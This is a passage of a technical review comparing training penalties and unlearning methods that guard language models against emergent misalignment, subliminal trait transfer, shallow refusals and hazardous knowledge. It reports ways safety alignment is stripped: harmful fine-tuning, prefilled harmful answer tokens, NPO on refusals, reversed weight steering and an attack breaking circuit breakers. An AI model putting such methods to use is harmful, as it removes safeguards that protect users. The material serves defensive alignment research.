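Two of the other defences deliberately make the model act badly during training. A persona vector is the average difference between a model's activations when a system prompt tells it to be evil and when one tells it to be helpful. The provider adds this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already makes the model act evil, there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. Inoculation prompting does the same with a prompt, training the model under the instruction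 "You are an evil, malicious assistant" and removing it afterwards. The fifth defence, interleaving, mixes ordinary instruction-following examples into the customer's data.

### The five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets: insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. They then asked the models 24 open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table averages the smaller model's results over the four datasets, with 5% extra data for both kinds of interleaving.

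| Defence | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Incoherent answers, unrelated questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
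| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the middle column as a success because it means the defence let the model learn what was in the data. A provider would presumably be happy that the KL penalty reduced bad answers to medical questions from 52% to 36%. But the penalty applies whether the training data is harmful or harmless, so it could also block legitimate training.

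To test this, they made up an algebra task in which the operators trade meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, where it had been before training. None of the other defences had this problem. On the version with normal operators, the model scored 48% with the KL penalty and 37% without it.

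The swapped algebra is an extreme case, since the aligned model gives every correct answer a very low probability. A more realistic test used questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The KL penalty helped slightly there, raising the share of correct answers from 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 44.6%. How much the penalty hinders learning therefore seems to depend more on how improbable the new answers are under the aligned model than on how unfamiliar the subject is.

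Persona vectors failed on a different task, grade-school mathematics. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on it by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With a persona vector, it stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. Interleaving did not hurt accuracy. With a KL penalty of 0.1, accuracy reached 88%, but with a penalty of 1.0 it fell to 61%, below where the model started.

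LDIFS had no measurable effect on emergent misalignment. Results barely changed across strengths from 0.01 to 1, so the penalty may have been too weak at every setting, and the experiment doesn't rule out that penalising activation distance could help. The scores on the four harmful datasets come from single runs, so differences of a point or so between defences may be noise.

### Choosing extra data with a misaligned checkpoint

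Kaczér and colleagues judged interleaving with selected examples to be the best defence overall. To choose the examples, they first fine-tuned several models to be misaligned. They then measured how well these models and the aligned model predicted each answer in a general instruction dataset. If $L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's average loss per token on an answer, and $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the same loss averaged over the misaligned models, the answer's score is

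$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps answers with very low loss under the aligned model from dominating the ranking. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, an answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores 0.5, and one with losses of 1.0 and 1.1 scores 0.1.

Training on the highest-scoring answers resists misalignment because any movement toward the misaligned models makes those answers less likely, which raises the loss. The misaligned models therefore guide training without a push term and its risk of making the weights grow without limit.

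Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. So Kaczér and colleagues dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start. They also never used a misaligned model trained on the same subject as the customer's data. For instance, the examples used to protect the model during training on insecure code came from models misaligned by medical, legal and security advice.

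The method adds 5% overhead to training, plus one scoring pass over the instruction dataset that a provider can reuse for every customer. The approach is consistent with Alssum and colleagues' finding that replaying a small number of safety examples protects refusals better than elastic weight consolidation. Its advantage over the KL penalty is less clear in the 32-billion-parameter model, where misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 30.3% to 4.5% with selected examples and to 2.8% with the penalty. Adding more selected examples reduced the 4.5% rate further.

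### A model that is harmful in one subject only

Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on the same text the model was supposed to learn from, so the penalty interfered with that learning. Soligo and colleagues computed it on text about other subjects. They wanted to know why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes harmful in general instead of learning only to give bad medical advice.

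The experiments mainly used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time and bad advice on medical questions about 60% of the time. The researchers first tried to confine the harm to medical questions by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Reducing the bad advice to about a twelfth of the data removed the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

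This conflicts less than it might seem with the success of interleaving in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, because Soligo and colleagues were trying to eliminate misaligned answers entirely. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, random interleaving reduced misaligned answers after medical training from 19.8% to 4.4% in the smaller model and from 35.4% to 11.3% in the larger one.

The KL penalty did eliminate misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers wrote parallel versions of the medical examples on other subjects, such as finance, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. During training, they penalised any change in the probabilities that the model gave to either kind of answer. The resulting model still gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time. A model can therefore be harmful in only one area, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a model.

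To find out why, they compared narrow and broad versions of three kinds of change to the model: a single vector added to the activations in a middle layer, a very small LoRA adapter, and a larger one. They measured two things in each case.

The first was efficiency. They scaled each learned change to a range of lengths and measured the loss on the medical training data. The broad change reached a lower loss than the narrow one at a smaller length, and it still had the lower loss when each was at its best length.

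The second was stability. They replaced part of each change $x$ with noise $y$ at right angles to it,

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y,$$

and watched the training loss rise. At every noise level, it rose faster for the narrow change. Soligo and colleagues also found that the broad change had a larger effect, for its length, on the model's predictions of pretraining text. They take this as a sign that "misalignment in general" is a more prominent concept in what the model learned from that text.

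One possible reason that a model which is harmful about everything fits the medical data better than a narrow one is that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and confident mistakes greatly increase the loss. The loss on a correct token is 0.01 nats if the model gave it a probability of 99%, but 4.6 nats if the model gave it 1%. A model that gives bad advice on every subject avoids the loss that comes from misjudging the subject. Soligo and colleagues warn that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how other models generalise.

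The broad change moves the weights less than the narrow one, but it causes about twice as much KL divergence from the original model, on both medical and general questions. A penalty on weight distance would therefore tend to favour the broadly harmful model, while a KL penalty on non-medical questions favours the narrowly harmful one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could lead to a better-aligned solution without any penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the learning rate again, which can move a model from one solution to another. No run was clearly better aligned than another run with similar or higher training loss. Although they used only one dataset, the result supports the view that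 a model needs some explicit constraint to learn only the narrow behaviour.

### What happens after the penalty ends

Soligo and colleagues then took models that had learned the narrow behaviour, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same medical data. Under the penalty, these models had given misaligned answers to 0% of the general questions. Without it, the models with an added vector and those with LoRA adapters all moved to the broad solution. Ordinary fine-tuning also leads to this solution, with misaligned answers to about 40% of the general questions.

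The penalty held the model in place only while it was active. When the penalty ended, the model's outputs moved further from the reference. This was not a return to an earlier checkpoint, because the model had started as an ordinary aligned model and had never been broadly misaligned. Where a model goes after a constraint is removed depends on which solutions the data and the pretrained network favour, and these may or may not include an earlier checkpoint.

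A weak penalty can also hide misalignment. With lower penalties, some models gave no misaligned answers but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the learned change without further training. These models had already learned the broad direction, but too weakly for it to appear in their answers, so a developer who tested only the finished model would have missed it.

### Subliminal learning and a pull in one direction

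In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on text that the teacher wrote, even though the text has no visible connection with the trait. A careful reader could find the harmful examples in emergent misalignment, but would find nothing suspicious here. Cloud and colleagues showed that a model that likes owls can pass on this preference through lists of numbers. The effect is reliable only when teacher and student start from the same model.

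Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, used it to compare a KL penalty with a more targeted one. They gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model a malicious system prompt and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed visible traces of the prompt from the sequences and trained a fresh copy of the same model on up to 10,000 of them. The copy gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.6% of the time, up from 0% before training. The table gives averages over three runs and includes accuracy on the number task.

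| Training | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL, weight 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL, weight 1.0 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, weight 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| KL, weight 2.0 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, weight 5.0 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Penalty on one direction | 6.5% | 99.9% |

For the penalty on one direction, Liu and colleagues first compared how a malicious and a neutral system prompt change the probabilities that the original model gives to a fixed set of answers. This tells them how much each answer should count as a sign of the trait. During training, they track a single number $c$, the weighted change in the log-probabilities of these answers since training began. The penalty is

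$$\lambda\left[\max(0,\,c-\tau)^2+\max(0,\,-\tau-c)^2\right],$$

which is zero as long as $c$ stays between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.

The targeted penalty harms performance less than the KL penalty because it leaves the model free to change in every way it doesn't target. Elastic weight consolidation has a similar advantage over a uniform pull on the weights. In the experiment, the KL penalty reduced the malice but also made the model worse at the number sequences, while the targeted penalty left accuracy on them unchanged.

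The results from three runs are too noisy to show whether the targeted penalty or the strongest KL penalty removes more of the trait, but the difference in accuracy is clear. In a Llama model, however, the targeted penalty reduced a preference for owls from 17.8% to 0.6% but lowered task accuracy by about four points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It also requires the developer to know which trait to look for, while a KL penalty does not.

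In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied the same idea to emergent misalignment. They compared an aligned Llama model with a misaligned copy using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many separate features. They selected a small set of features that could make the aligned model misbehave when strengthened and repair the misaligned one when reversed. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty only when these features moved past their level in the aligned model in the harmful direction. Averaged over six subjects, emergent misalignment fell by 93%, performance on the trained task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

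In longer runs, however, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers for the same purpose. A targeted pull has few side effects because it blocks one route and leaves many others available, but with enough training the model may learn to use one of those instead. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether longer training could get around their penalty.

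### Penalties early or late in training

A penalty can still help if it is phased out during training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) kept a KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then reduced it steadily to zero. They tested this on five student models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which learned from worked mathematics solutions written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. The probability that a student named that animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.9 points with the fading penalty. Mathematics accuracy rose by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, although one Llama model lost about 7 points.

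Applying the penalty only during the first pass gave one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and the unwanted trait. Applying it only during the last pass did worse than a constant penalty, because by then the student had already picked up the trait and the penalty mainly interfered with the mathematics.

These results seem to contradict those of Soligo and colleagues, whose models became broadly misaligned once the penalty was gone. The difference may lie in which traits the remaining training data reinforce. Every example of bad medical advice still reinforces general misalignment, because general misalignment is the best way to predict it. A fondness for owls barely helps a model predict solutions to mathematics problems, so training on those solutions may do little to bring the trait back. Yanagisawa and colleagues also report averages over checkpoints from the whole run, including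 those from when the penalty was active, which could hide a rise in the trait toward the end.

### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Besides subject and timing, a penalty can focus on position within the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to the same requests 69% of the time, but only 2% of the time when they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model was already able to continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed by teaching it to start one.

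Qi and colleagues also compared the aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model completed it harmfully 42% of the time. With ten tokens, the rate was 52%.

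Alignment that depends on a few early tokens is easy to remove. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22% after two gradient steps, 76% after four and 88% after six. The early tokens changed most because the aligned model had given them very low probabilities, so they produced the largest gradients.

Qi and colleagues' defence limits how far fine-tuning can move these tokens. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$ of a training answer, the loss is

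$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}\right),$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The formula resembles the DPO loss, and its gradient fades in the same way. If training has raised the token's log-probability by $g$ above its value in the aligned model, the gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t g)$. This factor is 1 at the start. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

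Suppose the aligned model gives the third token of a harmful answer a probability of 1 in 10,000. Once training has raised this to about 7 in 10,000, the factor has dropped to 0.04, and learning on that token almost stops. For a later token with the same rise, the factor is still 0.90. This kind of fading slowed down DPO, but here it is useful. However, the factor is never negative, so the loss slows the rise in each training token's probability without reversing it.

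The constraint worked well against attacks on the Llama model. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. An attack that trained the model to adopt an absolutely obedient identity succeeded 8.1% of the time instead of 79.5%. Varying the constraint by token position was important. With $\beta_t=0.1$ everywhere, the rate of harmful answers after training on the harmful examples was still 86%. With $\beta_t=2$ everywhere, it was 0.5%, but accuracy after mathematics training was only 2%, compared with 37% for the varying constraint and 42% for ordinary fine-tuning.

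It is less clear that the constraint helps when the training data is harmless. After training on a summarisation dataset, the Llama model gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% with the constraint. But the constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same warmup had a rate of 3.8%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the warmup. This fits another observation by Qi and colleagues, that most of the damage from harmless data happens in the first ten steps. Warmup alone did not help against the harmful examples.

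The researchers also tried to make the alignment deeper. They trained the Llama model further on 256 harmful requests, often placing part of a harmful answer before the refusal to teach the model to stop midway. This increased its KL divergence from the base model on later tokens. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model then produced harmful output 2.8% of the time instead of 42%. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, it did so 55% of the time instead of 89%. The model that had moved further from its pre-intervention checkpoint was harder to make harmful, but it had also received extra safety training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of the training.

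### Where the reference itself is weak

Qi and colleagues' constraint did less well in a later test. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer models on 4,500 task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. After mathematics training, a Qwen model with the constraint complied with 80% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 94.5% without it. The constrained model's mathematics accuracy was 56%, no better than before training. But the measured safety benefit depends partly on the test, as the constraint reduced compliance from 71% to 11% on StrongREJECT, another set of requests.

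Their own method applies a KL penalty to particular tokens wherever they occur. To choose them, they compared the aligned model with its base model on harmful questions and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". The checkpoint from before alignment thus helps to identify the behaviour that the penalty should protect.

Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time while training a model on news classification. Task accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%. With a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary, the model complied with 73% of HarmBench requests. Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens lowered this to 69%, and also weighting those tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5%.

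The largest improvement came from correcting the reference. A penalty on the training data compares the fine-tuned model with the aligned one partway through the harmful answers in that data. There, even the aligned model may give "cannot" a low probability because its alignment is shallow, in which case a pull toward it protects very little. Wang and colleagues blended in the aligned model's predictions given the answer so far but not the harmful question, which reduced compliance to 10.5%. The final version, which reduces this correction later in the answer, had 13.5% compliance on HarmBench and did slightly better on StrongREJECT. After mathematics training with this version, the Qwen model complied with 29.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% before fine-tuning.

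## Pushing a model away from a checkpoint

Wang and colleagues corrected a weak reference and kept pulling the model toward it. Pulling toward a reference checkpoint makes little sense when the checkpoint contains something the developer wants to remove, because the pull would preserve part of it. The model may have learned hazardous biology from its pretraining text or picked up a bad trait during fine-tuning. It may also have a backdoor, a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase planted in the training data, that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave.

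Retraining the model from scratch without the data that caused the problem is the cleanest remedy, but it is usually too expensive, so developers start from the existing model and add a push term.

When a reference is wrong about only some prompts, the model doesn't need to be pushed away from it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* proposes ignoring the reference on the pairs it ranks wrongly, which improved on ordinary DPO by an average of 41% in relative terms across standard tests of instruction following.

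### Gradient ascent

The simplest way to push a model away from a checkpoint is gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the answers in a dataset, where ordinary fine-tuning would raise it. The dataset is called the forget set and holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. For an answer $y$, gradient ascent minimises the log-probability $\log\pi(y)$, which has no lower bound.

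In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all the authors and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are fictitious, a model trained only on the remaining authors shows what successful forgetting looks like.

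When gradient ascent was used to remove 1% of the authors, forgetting peaked at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. The benchmark measures forgetting by how closely the model resembles one retrained without those authors. A retrained model answers questions about unknown authors fluently but wrongly, whereas gradient ascent soon produced repeated words and gibberish. The model also lost its ability to answer other questions. The best stopping point varied between runs with no clear pattern.

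### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), takes the DPO loss and drops the preferred answer:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

The gradient of this loss is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi(y)^{\beta}}{\pi(y)^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta}}.$$

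This weight is 1 at the start, when the model and the reference are identical, and shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes less likely than under the reference. Qi and colleagues used the same kind of fading to slow the rise of harmful tokens, and here it slows the fall in the answer's probability.

The table shows the slope of each method's loss with respect to an answer's log-odds when the reference gives that answer a probability of 0.5. The slope is $1-\pi(y)$ for gradient ascent and $W(1-\pi(y))$ for NPO.

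| Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta=1$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.80 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000004 | 0.42 |

Gradient ascent's push almost doubles by the time the model has nearly forgotten the answer, whereas NPO with $\beta=1$ has lost 92% of its push by then. A smaller $\beta$ delays this fading. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO's push also grows at first and fades only later, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

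Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. Under gradient ascent, the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows with the logarithm of that number. In the one-answer example, doubling the length of a long run doubles the total change in log-odds under gradient ascent but adds only about $0.7/\beta$ under NPO. The NPO loss has a lower bound of zero, which it reaches only when the answer's probability is zero, so the model keeps changing, but slowly enough that the exact stopping point matters much less. In the TOFU runs, forgetting under NPO levelled off after several passes through the data and stayed there.

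### SCRUB

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular answers. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, instead reward distance from the original model itself. Their method, SCRUB, starts with a copy of an image classifier and minimises

$$\alpha\,D_{\text{retain}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{retain}}-D_{\text{forget}},$$

where each $D$ is the average KL divergence between the original model and the copy, with the original first, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, the data on which the model should keep performing well. The original checkpoint is thus something to imitate on one set of examples and to avoid on the other.

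Pushing alone lowered performance on the forget set, as intended, but also on the retain set. Adding the pull and optimising both together made the loss oscillate because the two goals interfered. SCRUB therefore alternates between one pass over the forget set, which pushes the model away from the checkpoint, and one pass over the retain set, which pulls it back. It finishes with several extra pulling passes to repair any remaining damage.

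How far the model should move depends on the purpose. If the forget set contains harmful biases, Kurmanji and colleagues want the model to make as many errors on it as possible. If it contains the records of people who asked for deletion, too many errors can reveal that someone's record was in the training data, because the predictions on it are unusually bad. For this case, they save a checkpoint after every training pass, measure the final model's error on similar examples it never trained on, and return to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that.

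"Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning" compares unlearning methods for bias removal, mislabelled data and privacy, and finds SCRUB the most consistent across the three. It suggests that some earlier methods may have done poorly because they assumed the right solution lies close to the original weights.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, pushes a model away from its own previous version. The current model first answers the prompts in a supervised dataset. Training then uses a DPO-style loss that always treats the human-written answer as preferred and the model's answer as rejected. The model that wrote the rejected answers also serves as the reference. The newly trained model then writes the next set of rejected answers.

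SPIN pushes the model away from its own answers because they are still distinguishable from human ones, rather than to remove hazardous knowledge, and it also trains the model toward the human answers. The process ends naturally when the two sets of answers have the same distribution, because the preferred and rejected examples then look alike and the average gradient is zero. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 without any new human data. However, matching the human answers also means that the model can't become better than the people who wrote the dataset.

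### Pushing on activations

Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer and found that a model can stop giving an answer while still computing everything needed to produce it. Two related methods therefore target the model's activations.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they asked about knowledge that leads up to or lies near the hazardous material. They also developed an unlearning method that later work calls RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). On hazardous text, it minimises

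$$\|h-\alpha u\|_2,$$

where $h$ is the model's activation, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $\alpha$ is a large number. On harmless text, it keeps the model close to the frozen original. Strictly speaking, the loss on hazardous text is a pull toward a meaningless point, so unlike gradient ascent it has a minimum.

Li and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced the model's accuracy on their questions while mostly preserving its general knowledge and conversational ability. They warn that knowledge of attacks is also useful for defence, and suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers.

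Later tests were less favourable. *SoSBench* (2025) applied RMU to two open models and found that safety improved only slightly, mostly because the models had become worse at biology. The benefit didn't extend to other subjects, and accuracy fell on science-heavy tests. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU disturbs activations indiscriminately, although harmful and harmless knowledge share many features.

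Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, don't need a random target. On harmful answers, they minimise

$$\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h,h_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the new activation points in the same direction as the original one and 0 when the two are at right angles. The push stops at a right angle because the loss is already zero, and pointing the activation in the opposite direction would not lower it further. A separate term penalises any change in activations on ordinary conversations. At the start of training all the weight is on the push, and by the end the two terms have equal weight.

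A model that already refuses harmful requests doesn't produce the activations the method is supposed to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. For the Llama model, they also added refusals to the retain set so that the push wouldn't damage them.

They then tested the models under nine attacks and, as a control, with no attack. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded and scores out of 10 for ordinary conversation.

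| Model | Harmful requests answered, average | When the attacker starts the answer | Conversation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 4.9% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | 84.9% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.00 |

The middle column is the clearest evidence that the push reached beyond the first few tokens. However, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) broke the defence every time with an improved attack that alters the model's numerical representation of the prompt.

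### Pushing on weights

A developer can also push without an objective. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues fine-tune a model to do the unwanted thing, record how the weights changed, and move the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\lambda\,(\theta_{\mathrm{bad}}-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The weight change in brackets is called a task vector. The full formula is the averaging formula with a negative mixing weight. The developer chooses $\lambda$ after training by testing several values, so the push has a fixed size and can't grow without limit.

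"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent on the same comments eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion.

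A task vector contains more than the unwanted behaviour. A model trained on toxic comments also learns to write short, informal text, and subtracting the vector removes some of that style too. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) addresses this with contrastive weight steering, which fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then uses the difference between their weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights by $(3,\,1)$ in the good copy and by $(3,\,-1)$ in the bad copy. Subtracting the bad copy's change would move the first weight by $-3$, although that weight's change has nothing to do with the behaviour. The difference between the copies is $(0,\,2)$, so adding it leaves the first weight unchanged.

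Fierro and Roger used weight steering to make models less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and to restore some of the refusals that fine-tuning had weakened, while keeping the gains on the new task. Before general ability suffered, weight steering could often change behaviour in unfamiliar situations more than activation steering could. Fierro and Roger also reversed the arithmetic to make models misaligned.

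An objective can reward weight distance directly as well, an approach whose main interest is whether it keeps unlearned material from returning.

### Why pushing is harder than pulling

A model pulled all the way to a reference checkpoint is at least as good as that checkpoint, but a push specifies only what the model should move away from. If gradient ascent reduces a hazardous answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.01, the other 0.49 moves to other outputs, and the objective is equally satisfied whether those are refusals, plausible mistakes or strings of brackets. Most possible changes to a working network would break it, so damaging the model is an easy way to satisfy a push.

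Rewarding KL divergence from a reference checkpoint doesn't specify whether a hazardous answer should become more or less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the answer with probability 0.9. Lowering this to 0.5 or raising it to 0.999 produces the same forward KL divergence, about 0.37, and the divergence grows without limit as the probability approaches either 0 or 1. When the model starts as an exact copy of the reference, the divergence is at its minimum and its slope is zero, so the reward initially doesn't push the model in either direction. Small differences from other parts of training determine which way it goes.

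Some earlier unlearning methods maximised KL divergence on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues advise against this because higher divergence did not mean better forgetting in their TOFU runs. Divergence exploded under gradient ascent as the model broke down, but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO, which forgot better.

The push can also outweigh the rest of the objective. This happened in the one-variable example once the negative coefficient was as large in magnitude as the curvature of the loss on the new data.

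### Increasing the push in image generation

*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of a push while training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each prompt, a frozen copy of the original model, the reference, made 16 images, and the best- and worst-scoring ones were paired. Training then reduced the model's prediction error on the best image plus $\lambda$ times its error on the worst. A negative $\lambda$ pushes the model away from the reference's worst images, but not from the reference as a whole.

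The table gives results on GenEval, which checks whether an image shows the objects in the prompt, and on ImageReward, which predicts human ratings. Guidance is a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely.

| $\lambda$ | GenEval, no guidance | GenEval, strong guidance | ImageReward, strong guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
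| −0.1 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| −10 | diverged | diverged | diverged |

The mildest push had little effect and may have helped slightly. At −1, the model lost nearly all of its gains when sampled without guidance, and its predicted human ratings were far below those of the untrained model. GenEval under strong guidance fell by only 0.04, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed most of the damage.

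Han and colleagues also turned the push into a pull. They train $2v_{\text{old}}-v$ to match the bad image, where $v$ is the model's prediction and $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of a running average of its recent versions. With $v_{\text{old}}$ held fixed, this pulls $v$ toward a point on the opposite side of $v_{\text{old}}$ from the bad target and equally far away. The loss can't fall below zero. A variant reached 0.84 on GenEval, compared with 0.77 for the best ordinary push. The lower limit on the loss doesn't guarantee stability, though, and this version also diverged with a weight of +10.

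### Unlearning refusals in one subject

A push can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, used NPO to remove refusals instead of knowledge. A company might want this if its security staff need a model that answers questions about cyberattacks. The researchers collected refusals from two aligned seven-billion-parameter models, used those refusals as the forget set, and checked whether the models still refused requests on other subjects.

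Removing refusals about cybersecurity had fairly limited effects on other subjects. In the Mistral model, it cut refusals about cybersecurity from 67% to 6% and refusals about public safety from 94% to 64%, but hardly changed those about bias. Removing refusals about public safety did much wider damage. The table compares NPO with ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers, each with and without a retain set of harmless instructions and refusals on other subjects.

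| Refusal rate after training | Mistral: safety (target) | Mistral: cyber | Mistral: bias | Qwen: safety (target) | Qwen: cyber | Qwen: bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 94% | 67% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| NPO | 37% | 10% | 40% | 18% | 13% | 62% |
| NPO with retain set | 41% | 70% | 57% | 16% | 55% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning | 26% | 17% | 45% | 13% | 5% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning with retain set | 28% | 99% | 96% | 16% | 75% | 85% |

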